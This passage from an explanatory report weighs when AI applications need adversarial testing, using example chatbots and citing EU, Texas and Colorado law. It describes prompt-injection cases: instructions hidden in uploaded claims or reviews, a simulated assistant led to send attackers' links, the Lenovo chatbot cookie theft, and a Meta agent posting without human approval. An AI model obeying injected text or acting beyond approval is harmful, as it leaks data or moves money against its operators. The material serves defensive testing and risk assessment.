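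The insurer's assistant must also read the documents that claimants upload, so the insurer can't keep outside text from reaching the model. Some organisations let outside text in without noticing. Kaya and colleagues looked at 100 online shops with chatbots, 36 of which displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. When they questioned those shops' chatbots, 13 gave details from the reviews. Anyone who could post a review on those 13 sites could put text in front of the model.

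The insurer can restrict the model's output more easily than its input. If its software accepts only a yes or no and an amount up to $500, a claimant can't obtain a poem or a computer program, whatever the documents contain. But an instruction hidden in the documents could still raise a $200 payment to $500.

### Narrow by model

The bank's fraud classifier has no forbidden abilities for a jailbreak to unlock, because it can only turn a fixed set of numbers into a score. Fraudsters can still make it give the wrong score. A classifier learns from past examples which combinations of inputs tend to go with fraud, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. An attacker looks for changes that lower the score but leave the crime just as profitable. If large payments from new accounts score high, a thief might wait until the account is older or split one payment into several. The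 classifier then misses the fraud, even though each input is valid and it works as its builders intended.

In the real phishing case mentioned earlier, attackers got fake pages past a detector by cropping or stretching a company's logo. The detector no longer matches the altered logo to the brand, but a person still recognises it and may type in a password. The attackers did not need access to the detector's internals to do this. The bank should therefore look for changes of this kind in its own payments. A collection of jailbreaks would not help it.

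Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, suggests in CIO's article that companies replace large models with small language models focused on one subject. This might make an application narrower, but small size alone doesn't keep a model on task. Instructions didn't confine the two smallest models that Lei and colleagues tested, general-purpose versions of Qwen-3, which refused only 19% and 37% of plain off-task questions. Their off-task answers may be worse than a large model's.

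### What off-task use costs

The most direct cost is the usage bill. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a normal customer question takes 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000. If off-task conversations cost ten times as much as normal ones and make up 5% of the total, they account for about a third of the bill. Kale offered the 5% as a possibility, not a measurement. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, doubts that the expense matters much to large organisations, because most have flat-rate contracts or run their own models.

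A small business that pays by use is more exposed, though its chatbot may stop working before the bill becomes enormous. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites and found 37 with a visible chatbot that didn't work. Thirteen of those had used up their OpenAI quota, but the researchers didn't establish why. A spending cap and a limit on messages per visitor contain the cost, but setting them too low also cuts off customers with long questions.

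The embarrassment depends on what the chatbot produces. CX Foundation calls the Chipotle episode a minor embarrassment at most, and reserves "serious trust crisis" for cases involving prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Answers about dangerous subjects can also be embarrassing. According to Fast Company, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

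A company may also have to honour what its chatbot says. Thoughtworks' *When chatbots mislead* recounts how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Lei and colleagues cite this case as a warning of what may follow when an assistant answers off-task questions. The case doesn't fit their argument well, because a question about fares was within the chatbot's task, and refusing every off-task question would not have prevented the error. The retailer therefore needs to check that its assistant's answers are accurate as well as that it stays on task.

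### When the same model is publicly available

Access to a model arguably adds danger only if it lets someone do what they couldn't do otherwise. If a customer can get the same Python program from a free public chatbot, the retailer doesn't make the world less safe by supplying it. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group pointed to the same alternative when he asked CIO, "Couldn't they just use ChatGPT for free?", though his question was about how many people would bother to misuse a company's chatbot.

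This argument is largely right for the retailer, because its chatbot has no customer accounts to reveal and can't issue refunds. Kale replies that free services limit heavy use while many company chatbots don't, but that difference affects the retailer's bill. The argument also covers only harm that a user could cause with the answers. It doesn't cover promises to customers, since a refund offer from a public chatbot wouldn't commit the retailer to anything, while one from its own chatbot might.

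It fails when the application offers something that the public service doesn't, most obviously private data. A public chatbot can't show a stranger someone else's insurance claim, but the insurer's assistant might.

Tools have the same effect. In another part of their simulation, Kaya and colleagues gave the water-bottle assistant a tool for notifying sales staff, then tried to make it send an attacker's link to a channel visible to the whole organisation. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in about 37% of runs. The stricter system prompts, which had stopped the same kind of attack from producing code, made no difference. Success did depend on the model. All three Gemini models sent the link every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Employees would have received the link from their own company's software, which an attacker couldn't arrange through a public chatbot.

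The argument also fails if the application gives people a less protected model than the public gets. This can happen unintentionally, since Claude Opus 5 was less cautious through the bare API than on claude.ai, and a downloaded model comes without its developer's server-side filters. A company that builds tools for biologists may also have special access that the model's developer denies to the public. Even an identical model can give a wrongdoer an advantage if the chatbot requires no login, because the developer then sees only the company's account, not the individual user, unless the company passes on a safety identifier.

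St-Maurice himself thinks off-task answers may be a symptom of a bigger problem, since an attacker who gets a chatbot to write code will wonder what else it will do. The retailer's chatbot may offer an attacker nothing of value, but the insurer needs to find out what its chatbot will do.

### A check with 50 ordinary requests

An integrator can find out in an afternoon whether ordinary users can take its application off task. A set of 50 test requests, for example, can cover several kinds of request and still be small enough to mark by hand.

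1. *Write 50 off-task requests before trying any of them.* They should be things an ordinary person might type, with no tricks or disguises. A retailer could write ten each for computer code, general knowledge, homework, creative writing, and legal or medical advice. Two colleagues should agree that each request is off-task and discard the doubtful ones. The dispute over Rufus and computer chips shows why.

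2. *Fix the pass criteria in writing.* The application passes a request if it declines or steers the user back to its task without doing any useful part of the work. It fails if it does the work, even if it apologises first or returns to the shop's products afterwards. By this standard Rufus would have failed on a plainly off-task question if it had answered in full and then linked to laptops.

3. *Use the finished application.* The tester should use the interface that customers use, with the real system prompt and documents, and start a new conversation for each request. Any tools should run on test accounts.

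4. *Ask 50 legitimate questions too.* Without them, a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

5. *Count the failures and apply a rule chosen in advance.* The table gives one possible rule.

| Off-task requests fulfilled | How to treat the application |
|---|---|
| 0 | As narrow for ordinary users |
| 1 to 4 | As unsettled: tighten the instructions or add a filter, then repeat with 50 new requests |
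| 5 or more | As general-purpose: assume that users can reach anything the model can do |

The threshold of five in 50 is a judgement. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a curious customer needs only a few tries and no skill. At the rates Lei and colleagues measured for plain questions, an assistant would fail about 1 request in 50 if built on GPT-5, about 15 in 50 on Llama-3.3 and about 46 in 50 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The integrator should repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

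If the application counts as general-purpose, the integrator can test a wider range of behaviour, in line with the Microsoft red team's advice to match tests to what a model can do. The integrator can also narrow the application, for example by replacing the chat box with a menu of questions.

A count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, and it is little guide to how the application handles disguised requests. Qwen-3 (235B) would probably pass all 50, yet it answered 71% of the disguised questions. The retailer may decide to accept that risk. If an application holds private data or can act through tools, as the insurer's can, its owner should assume that a hostile user can get past the instructions, whatever the count.

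## Deciding whether an application needs adversarial testing

Checking an application with 50 ordinary requests takes an afternoon, which almost any organisation can spare. More serious adversarial testing can take days or weeks of skilled work, and people disagree about which organisations should do it. Some want every deployer to test, while others would leave the work mainly to model developers or reserve it for applications where a failure would do real damage. Some critics also think organisations expect too much of red teaming.

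### The case for testing every application

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, comes close to the view that everyone should test. Its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) argues that most firms that build or deploy generative AI, even small ones, should be able to do useful red teaming within their budget. One person can try a handful of harms by hand, while a large firm can assemble a team with automated tools. Ofcom also explains that application builders often test for themselves after the model's developer has done so, because each application has its own users and likely harms, and developers don't always share their full results.

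Ofcom cites Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI features. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many who knew little about AI still got past the filters through creativity and persistence. So a tester doesn't have to be an AI specialist. But these were experienced hackers, and a shop's staff might do less well.

Ofcom claims only that firms can do this, which is weaker than saying they all should. The claim comes from a discussion paper, which is not formal guidance and deals mainly with harmful content on services such as social media and search engines. Ofcom also asks in the paper how smaller services could best do this work, so it evidently didn't consider the matter settled.

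Security vendors go further, and they profit if their readers agree. In *You can't firewall a conversation*, Donnchadh Casey, a vice-president at F5, which sells AI security, argues that companies deploying AI need automated testing even to establish a baseline. His best argument is that people can't replay thousands of hostile conversations by hand every time a company updates a model or a system prompt. He describes a global bank with more than 50 uses for AI that it couldn't launch because it couldn't prove to its own auditors that they were safe. Red teaming then supplied the evidence. Casey doesn't name the bank, and a company with 50 AI systems has a different problem from a shop with one chatbot. Even he thinks security becomes critical only when an organisation builds something of its own, not when its employees use a product like ChatGPT.

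Mindgard's *What is AI Red Teaming?* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that every organisation deploying AI should have a red-teaming programme. Mindgard, which sells AI red teaming, infers this from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, in which it says simple attacks proved more effective than sophisticated ones.

Mindgard's conclusion doesn't follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques, such as handwritten prompts, often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. (Gradient-based methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards the attacker's goal.) This finding compares two ways of attacking a product. Mindgard's conclusion also requires every deployer to have something worth attacking, which tests of Microsoft's own products can't show.

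Given Microsoft's finding, an organisation can't assume it is safe on the grounds that attacks require rare skills. But the finding also weakens the case for specialist staff, since a capable generalist can write prompts by hand too. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to begin with what a system can do and where people use it. The same model might help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and a failure would matter far more with patient records.

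Mindgard supports its case with figures from IBM's 2026 study of data breaches. Breaches involving AI cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general, and more than 20% of organisations reported breaches that targeted their AI models or applications. However, all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how common these breaches are among organisations in general. Mindgard describes the $6 million as the cost of "AI-enabled" breaches, which could include cases where criminals used AI as a tool, and a company wouldn't prevent those by testing its own chatbot.

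### The case for leaving it to model developers

Early official rules put the duty to red team on the companies that build foundation models. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, cites a 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act, which covers adversarial testing by developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". There is a good argument for this arrangement, though the paper doesn't argue that deployers should be exempt. If a thousand shops use the same model and each pays someone to look for the same jailbreak, they do the same work a thousand times, whereas the developer can look once and protect all of them with its fix.

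The argument is also strong for finished products. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison lists more than a dozen AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack, in which researchers had shown that an attacker could steal data through prompt injection. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. A company that only subscribes to Slack could not have made that fix itself.

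It is much weaker for an organisation that combines tools itself. Willison warns that vendors can't protect people who do this, because the danger comes from the combination. In their 2024 review, Feffer and Sinha also found that most of the vulnerabilities researchers had reported to developers persisted. Developers may have become more responsive since then, but they still can't test the permissions the insurer gives its assistant.

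### The case against relying on red teaming

Feffer and Sinha's charge of "security theater" rests partly on six public exercises, including those on Bing Chat and GPT-4 and a large event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The published accounts often left out how the company had dealt with the problems, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had solved them. A company that announces it has red-teamed a product without saying what it found or changed reassures people without telling them much.

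The fact that all six cases ended in a release is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Feffer and Sinha found their cases through public reports and news stories, where a cancelled product would be less likely to appear. As a counterexample, Ofcom mentions that OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Feffer and Sinha object to treating red teaming as sufficient, but they acknowledge that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

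They also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would accept, such as leaks of private information. An integrator, such as an insurer, that copied its tests from this literature could test mostly for offensive language and very little for leaks of claimants' records.

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They think prompting a finished system is valuable but too narrow, because failures often grow out of an organisation's routine practices. Majumdar and colleagues similarly want red teams to start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. The retailer might find that a well-written page of answers is enough, in which case it has no chatbot to test.

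Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation ranks the findings, fixes the important ones and verifies the fixes. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the fixes because they are eager to launch. The critics don't conclude that organisations should avoid testing risky applications, but before an organisation pays for a test, it should make sure that someone has the authority to delay the launch or remove a feature if the results are bad.

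### Letting the risk decide

An organisation that tests according to risk spends its money where a failure would matter most. Microsoft's red team plans its work this way, starting with possible harms and working backwards to how someone could cause them. The main objection is that an organisation may not know its risks until it tests. For example, few airlines would have worried much about a chatbot that answers questions about fares. A list of conditions partly answers this objection, because an organisation can check most of them by looking at how it built the application, without imagining every attack.

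A public application has a greater need for testing because strangers can attack it as often as they like, sometimes without logging in. An internal tool has fewer users, and the company knows who they are, but employees can still misuse it and outsiders may reach it through emails or documents.

Content is untrusted if someone outside the organisation could have written it, as with a product review or an uploaded receipt. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and may reveal any private information it also receives. Private data, such as customer records, therefore add much more risk when the model can read them than when they are in a database that the application can't query.

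An application that can take actions can cause harm that a wrong answer alone can't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. The insurer's assistant could log in to the payment system legitimately and still approve a payment the insurer would not have allowed. To judge the risk, the insurer needs to know the largest action the assistant can take, how often it can repeat that action and whether anyone can reverse it.

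Vulnerable users can be harmed even without an attacker. Ofcom imagines a social media platform adding a chatbot that children are likely to use and that produces images and sound. Testers might discover that a misspelled request gets pornographic material past the filter. Ofcom also suggests testing innocent requests, and cites the advice from Google's AI Overviews that eating rocks can be healthy.

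An application used for consequential decisions, such as refusing an insurance claim, needs accuracy and fairness tests even if nobody is likely to attack it. It also needs adversarial testing if somebody stands to gain by changing the decision.

A model update or a new system prompt, tool or source of documents can make earlier test results obsolete. Such changes are mostly a reason to repeat tests the application already needed, since a model update alone doesn't make a harmless chatbot dangerous.

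One condition alone rarely settles whether an application needs adversarial testing, because certain combinations of conditions are far more dangerous than any of them alone. Public exposure, for instance, matters much less if the application holds no private data and can only answer questions.

### Removing a permission instead of testing it

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", says an AI system has the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from such a system by placing an instruction in something the model will read. The model follows the instruction, collects the private data and uses a tool to send it to the attacker. The theft fails if the system lacks any one of the three features.

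Willison points out that an application can leak data by loading an image from an outside website or by showing the user a link to click. An organisation that has only removed its assistant's ability to send email may therefore still be at risk of leaks.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures could have better odds. Models have improved since he wrote, but Gray Swan's results for GPT-6 Astra show that repeated attempts can still succeed. Willison was still applying the trifecta to new products in 2026.

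Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends his idea from stolen data to harmful actions. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, a stretch of work after which the model starts afresh.

| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access to private data | Has access to sensitive systems or private data |
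| Ability to communicate externally | Can change state or communicate externally |

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment or deleting a file. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously. A person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

The broader wording matters for the insurer. A fraudster who hides an instruction in a repair estimate may only want a larger payment. The trifecta doesn't cover this attack, because no private data need to leave the company. The Rule of Two does, because the assistant reads untrusted documents, has access to the payment system and can move money.

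Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that reads and answers email. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The builder could prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by giving it no access to real private data, or by having the user check each draft before it goes to an unfamiliar address.

Any of these restrictions can remove the need for a particular test. A red team that attacks the unrestricted assistant can only estimate how often the theft succeeds, and the estimate may be out of date after the next model update. If the assistant can't send anything to a stranger, its owner no longer needs that estimate, but does need to confirm that the restriction works, which a conventional software test can settle. Restrictions also make the product less useful, so the owner has to decide whether the feature is worth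 the testing and the remaining risk.

Meta states several limits of the rule. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and an agent can make mistakes or give false information when nobody is attacking. Two of the properties can also be enough to cause some harm. For example, Kaya and colleagues made their simulated sales assistant send staff an attacker's link without needing to steal private data. An application that satisfies the rule may still need testing for the failures that remain.

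### What went wrong in real applications

Known incidents suggest which checks would have helped. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused the discount.

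In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. An employee would have caught the error by asking the chatbot about each policy and comparing its answers with the website. This didn't require a red team's skills, because Moffatt had asked a sincere question. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT launched. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on this, because it held the company responsible for everything on its website.

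Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reports that researchers at Cybernews needed only one 400-character prompt to get session cookies from Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena. Session cookies are the data that keeps a person logged in to a website. The prompt made the chatbot produce malicious web code, which a browser then ran. This is a form of cross-site scripting, a decades-old type of attack. According to TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker*, the cookies belonged to human support agents, so an attacker could have taken over their accounts. Lenovo fixed the flaw, but CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot* reports that it is unclear whether criminals had already used it.

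An ordinary web security test would probably have found the flaw if the tester had treated the chatbot's output as untrusted. The researchers' findings, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, include missing checks on the chatbot's input and output and a website that ran unverified code. Casey instead says that Lenovo's other systems carried out the chatbot's instructions without checking whether it was authorised to give them. The researchers' list fits scripting better, but on either account the fix belongs in the software around the model. A red team that only judged whether Lena's answers were offensive or false could have missed the flaw.

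Casey also cites a breach at Asana, which makes project-management software. The part of its system that connects AI tools to customers' data exposed some organisations' data to others. He gives no figure for the cost. He calls this a classic bug, although he thinks it is harder to notice when the leaked data appear in fluent sentences. Ordinary security testers could have checked for it by using one customer's account to request another's data.

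In spring 2026, strangers used company chatbots for their own purposes, and the chatbots failed in different ways. Amazon's answered off-task requests, which used a little computing and drew some ridicule. Testing it with ordinary off-task requests would have revealed the problem. Chipotle reportedly had to change its system after outsiders reached its chatbot through the server. If those disputed reports are right, an ordinary test of the server would have been the way to find the weakness.

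A more serious incident from 2026 is poorly documented. HackerNoobTips (2026), a computer security blog, reports that in March an AI agent used by Meta's engineers posted a reply on an internal forum without human approval. The reply contained bad advice and led to unauthorised employees having access to company and user data for about two hours. The blog says Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and mentions no financial cost.

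If the account is accurate, a simple functional test could have shown that the agent was able to post without approval. Only a broader red-team exercise that also examined how employees use an agent's advice might have revealed the rest. Nobody had attacked the agent, and when Meta published the Rule of Two less than five months earlier, it warned that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

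None of these six incidents clearly required a red team to find the underlying weakness. But they are a poor sample, because successful red teaming prevents incidents and leaves nothing to report. Researchers found the weaknesses on Willison's list by attacking the products. The insurer's assistant is more like those products than like Air Canada's chatbot, because it combines private data with outside documents.

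### Decisions for the retailer, the insurer and the bank

| Condition | Retailer's chatbot | Insurer's assistant | Bank's fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Anyone can use it | Claimants reach it through a form | Anyone making a payment affects its input |
| Untrusted content | Visitors' messages | Uploaded documents | Numbers that a fraudster can influence, but no text |
| Private data | None | Claims and personal details | Account data, but it returns only a score |
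| Power to act | None | Approves payments of up to $500 | Its score can block a payment |
| Vulnerable users | No particular group | Some claimants in distress | Some customers who urgently need their money |
| Consequential decisions | None, but it can misstate a policy | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the model | When the supplier updates it | When the supplier updates it | When the bank retrains it |

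The retailer doesn't need a red team, or any adversarial testing beyond the check with 50 off-task requests. It needs to compare the chatbot's answers with its returns policy, because the chatbot is most likely to cost the retailer money through a mistake like Air Canada's. The retailer should also arrange an ordinary security test of the chat software, or ask the supplier for the results of one.

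Lenovo's case is a reason not to skip the security test. Lena was also a customer service chatbot, and the attack reached the accounts of human staff. If the retailer's employees read chats in a browser while they are logged in to customer accounts, a similar flaw could expose those accounts even though the chatbot has no access to them. The retailer should reconsider its decision if it lets the chatbot look up orders or issue refunds.

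The insurer needs adversarial testing before launch. It shouldn't let the assistant approve payments alone in its present form, because the assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule. The $500 limit caps each payment but not the number of payments, so a thousand successful false claims could cost up to $500,000.

The insurer could have the assistant recommend payments and an employee approve them. It would then need less testing, though still some, because a busy employee may approve whatever the assistant suggests. Alternatively, it could keep automatic payments and add the kind of reliable check that Meta accepts in place of human approval. For example, conventional software might compare each amount with a list of normal repair costs and pay only into the account named in the policy. The check must use information that the claimant's documents can't alter, or a hidden instruction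 could defeat both the assistant and the check. Testers should then attack the whole system, and repeat the attack when the insurer changes the model, the instructions or the way it reads documents. The insurer also needs an accuracy test to measure how often the assistant rejects honest claims.

The bank also needs adversarial testing, but it differs from the kind used on chatbots. The trifecta and the Rule of Two concern prompt injection, so they don't apply here. The bank needs to have people who understand payment fraud try to get fraudulent payments past the classifier, using a copy that can't affect real accounts. It also has to measure how many legitimate payments the classifier blocks, because those mistakes harm honest customers. Fraudsters adapt to the bank's defences, so the bank should repeat the adversarial test regularly even if it hasn't changed the classifier.

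## What laws and standards require of developers and deployers

The insurer has good reason to attack its assistant before launch, but under the timetable as of October, no AI-specific law in the European Union, Texas or Colorado will require this in December 2026. The EU explicitly requires adversarial testing only from companies that train the most capable models. Texas protects some companies that discover violations through red teaming, while Colorado repealed a similar protection before it took effect. Most official advice on testing is voluntary for integrators.

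### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. OpenAI is therefore the provider of its model, and an insurer that builds a claims assistant on that model is both provider and deployer of the assistant.

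| | Article 55 | Article 15 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Main requirement | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system |
| Adversarial testing | Explicitly required | Not explicitly required, but the system must resist attacks | Not required |
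| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must attack the model in tests, using state-of-the-art methods, and keep a record of the work. A model poses systemic risk if its high-impact capabilities could significantly affect, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights, and the harm could spread through the many products built on it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold few companies reach. These companies must do the testing, but they don't have to keep a dedicated red team.

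Article 15 sets requirements for the finished system. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use and protect it against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal also requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the provider must take measures against specific attacks, such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits the general description, though the article doesn't name it. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a testing method, but a provider could hardly show that its system resists such attacks without trying some of them.

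Deployers have lighter duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think that normal use creates certain serious risks, it must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. So a deployer doesn't have to red team a high-risk system, but if it does and finds a serious problem, it may have a legal duty to act on it.

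The Act's duties for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. According to National Law Review, the duties for these systems, which include AI for recruitment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the guide artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The postponement did not affect Article 55.

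None of the three example applications seems to be high-risk under Annex III. The list includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, which covers the bank's classifier. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not payments for repairs, and nothing on it resembles a retailer's returns chatbot. The Act classifies these systems by purpose, but the insurer's assistant is a security risk because it handles untrusted documents and can make payments, so it may need adversarial testing even if it isn't high-risk under the Act.

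### When an integrator becomes a provider of the model

An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) noted that the Act recognised this possibility but left the circumstances unclear, and that the EU's AI Office expected it to affect very few companies. Commission guidelines published in July 2025 then gave an approximate threshold, under which an integrator becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider cover only the modification.

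An ordinary integrator will fall far below this threshold, since Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. But the threshold measures computing power, not loss of safety, so an integrator that fine-tunes a model may have good reason to repeat the safety tests even though the law still treats someone else as the model's provider.

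A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. Under Article 25, it does so if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a deployer who meets these criteria takes on a provider's duties. For example, an employer might buy a general-purpose assistant and configure it to rank job applicants. Once the postponed rules apply, the employer would have to meet Article 15 as well as Article 26.

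The original provider would normally have to supply information and technical access. The law firm Steptoe notes an exception where the original provider has expressly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer should therefore read the original provider's terms before changing the assistant's purpose, because it might have to demonstrate the system's security without that provider's help.

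### A comparison with financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their technology since January 2025. DORA covers information technology in general, so it can apply to the bank's classifier and the insurer's assistant whether or not they are high-risk under the AI Act.

| | Basic testing | Threat-led penetration testing |
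|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Most financial firms, with lighter rules for the smallest | Firms selected by the authorities |
| How often | At least yearly for systems that support critical or important functions | Normally at least every three years |
| What it involves | Methods such as vulnerability scans, code reviews and penetration tests | A simulated attack on live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers |
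| Who does it | Independent testers, who may be employees | Outside testers, or in-house testers under extra conditions |

Under DORA, the authorities select firms for threat-led testing based partly on how much a failure would affect the financial system and how exposed the firm's technology is. A firm that uses its own testers must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. DORA requires nearly every financial firm to carry out testing and most to use testers with some independence, but it doesn't require any firm to maintain a standing red team.

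Lawmakers could apply the same principle to AI by requiring basic tests for most applications that can cause real harm and expert attacks for a few. This would be harder to enforce because financial authorities already supervise the banks and insurers they select, while no comparable authority knows every company that has connected a language model to its customer records.

DORA also doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for AI-specific attacks. The cyber red-team research that Sinha and colleagues drew on didn't cover them. The insurer might commission a competent penetration test of its network in which nobody puts a hostile instruction in a repair estimate. To cover its assistant properly, it should include such attacks in the test's written scope.

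### Texas rewards testing and Colorado no longer does

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026. It doesn't require red teaming, but a defendant cannot be held liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus daily penalties if a violation continues.

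This is a weaker incentive to test than it sounds, because the act prohibits very little that an ordinary integrator is likely to do. Its prohibitions on private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A discriminatory effect alone does not prove that intent. If the retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy, the retailer hasn't violated this act and doesn't need the defence. A red team also seems unlikely to discover what its own company intended, though it might uncover something an employee had done without permission.

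Lawyers may also disagree about how far the defence extends. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes substantial compliance with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's generative AI profile, as a separate route to protection. The act itself appears to make that compliance a condition for relying on violations discovered through an internal review, which would make the defence narrower. The clause on red teaming mentions only discovering a violation, not fixing it, but a company would be unwise to assume that a court will excuse it for leaving a known problem in place.

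Test records may be more useful than the defence itself. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company how it evaluates its AI system, what limitations it knows about and how it monitors the system in use. A company that has tested its system and kept the results can answer more easily.

Colorado's 2024 AI act contained a similar defence with a stricter condition. A company had to discover and cure the violation, for instance through red teaming (text in the legal database Counsel Stack). That defence never became available, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old act would have taken effect (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law removes the old defences (privacy and technology think tank FPF, 2026), so older guides that recommend red teaming as legal protection in Colorado are out of date.

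The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and risks. The law does not require adversarial testing or give a special defence to those who carry it out.

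The new law still usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation, no matter how it was discovered. The attorney general can withhold this period if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that finds a violation in its own tests and ignores it could therefore be worse off than one that didn't know.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it further. FPF reports that the attorney general doesn't intend to enforce it before finishing the detailed rules.

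Once the law applies, it will probably have little effect on the three example applications. It excludes chatbots that only provide information, if they aren't intended for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention. It covers decisions on insurance claims, but insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance count as compliant in their insurance business.

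An audit duty requires an outside check even if nobody has complained, whereas a legal defence helps a company only after someone has accused it of a violation. Illinois Senate Bill 315 includes an audit duty for large frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Like Article 55, it places the burden on those developers, not on a retailer that uses one of their models to answer questions about returns.

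### Whether integrators should have more duties

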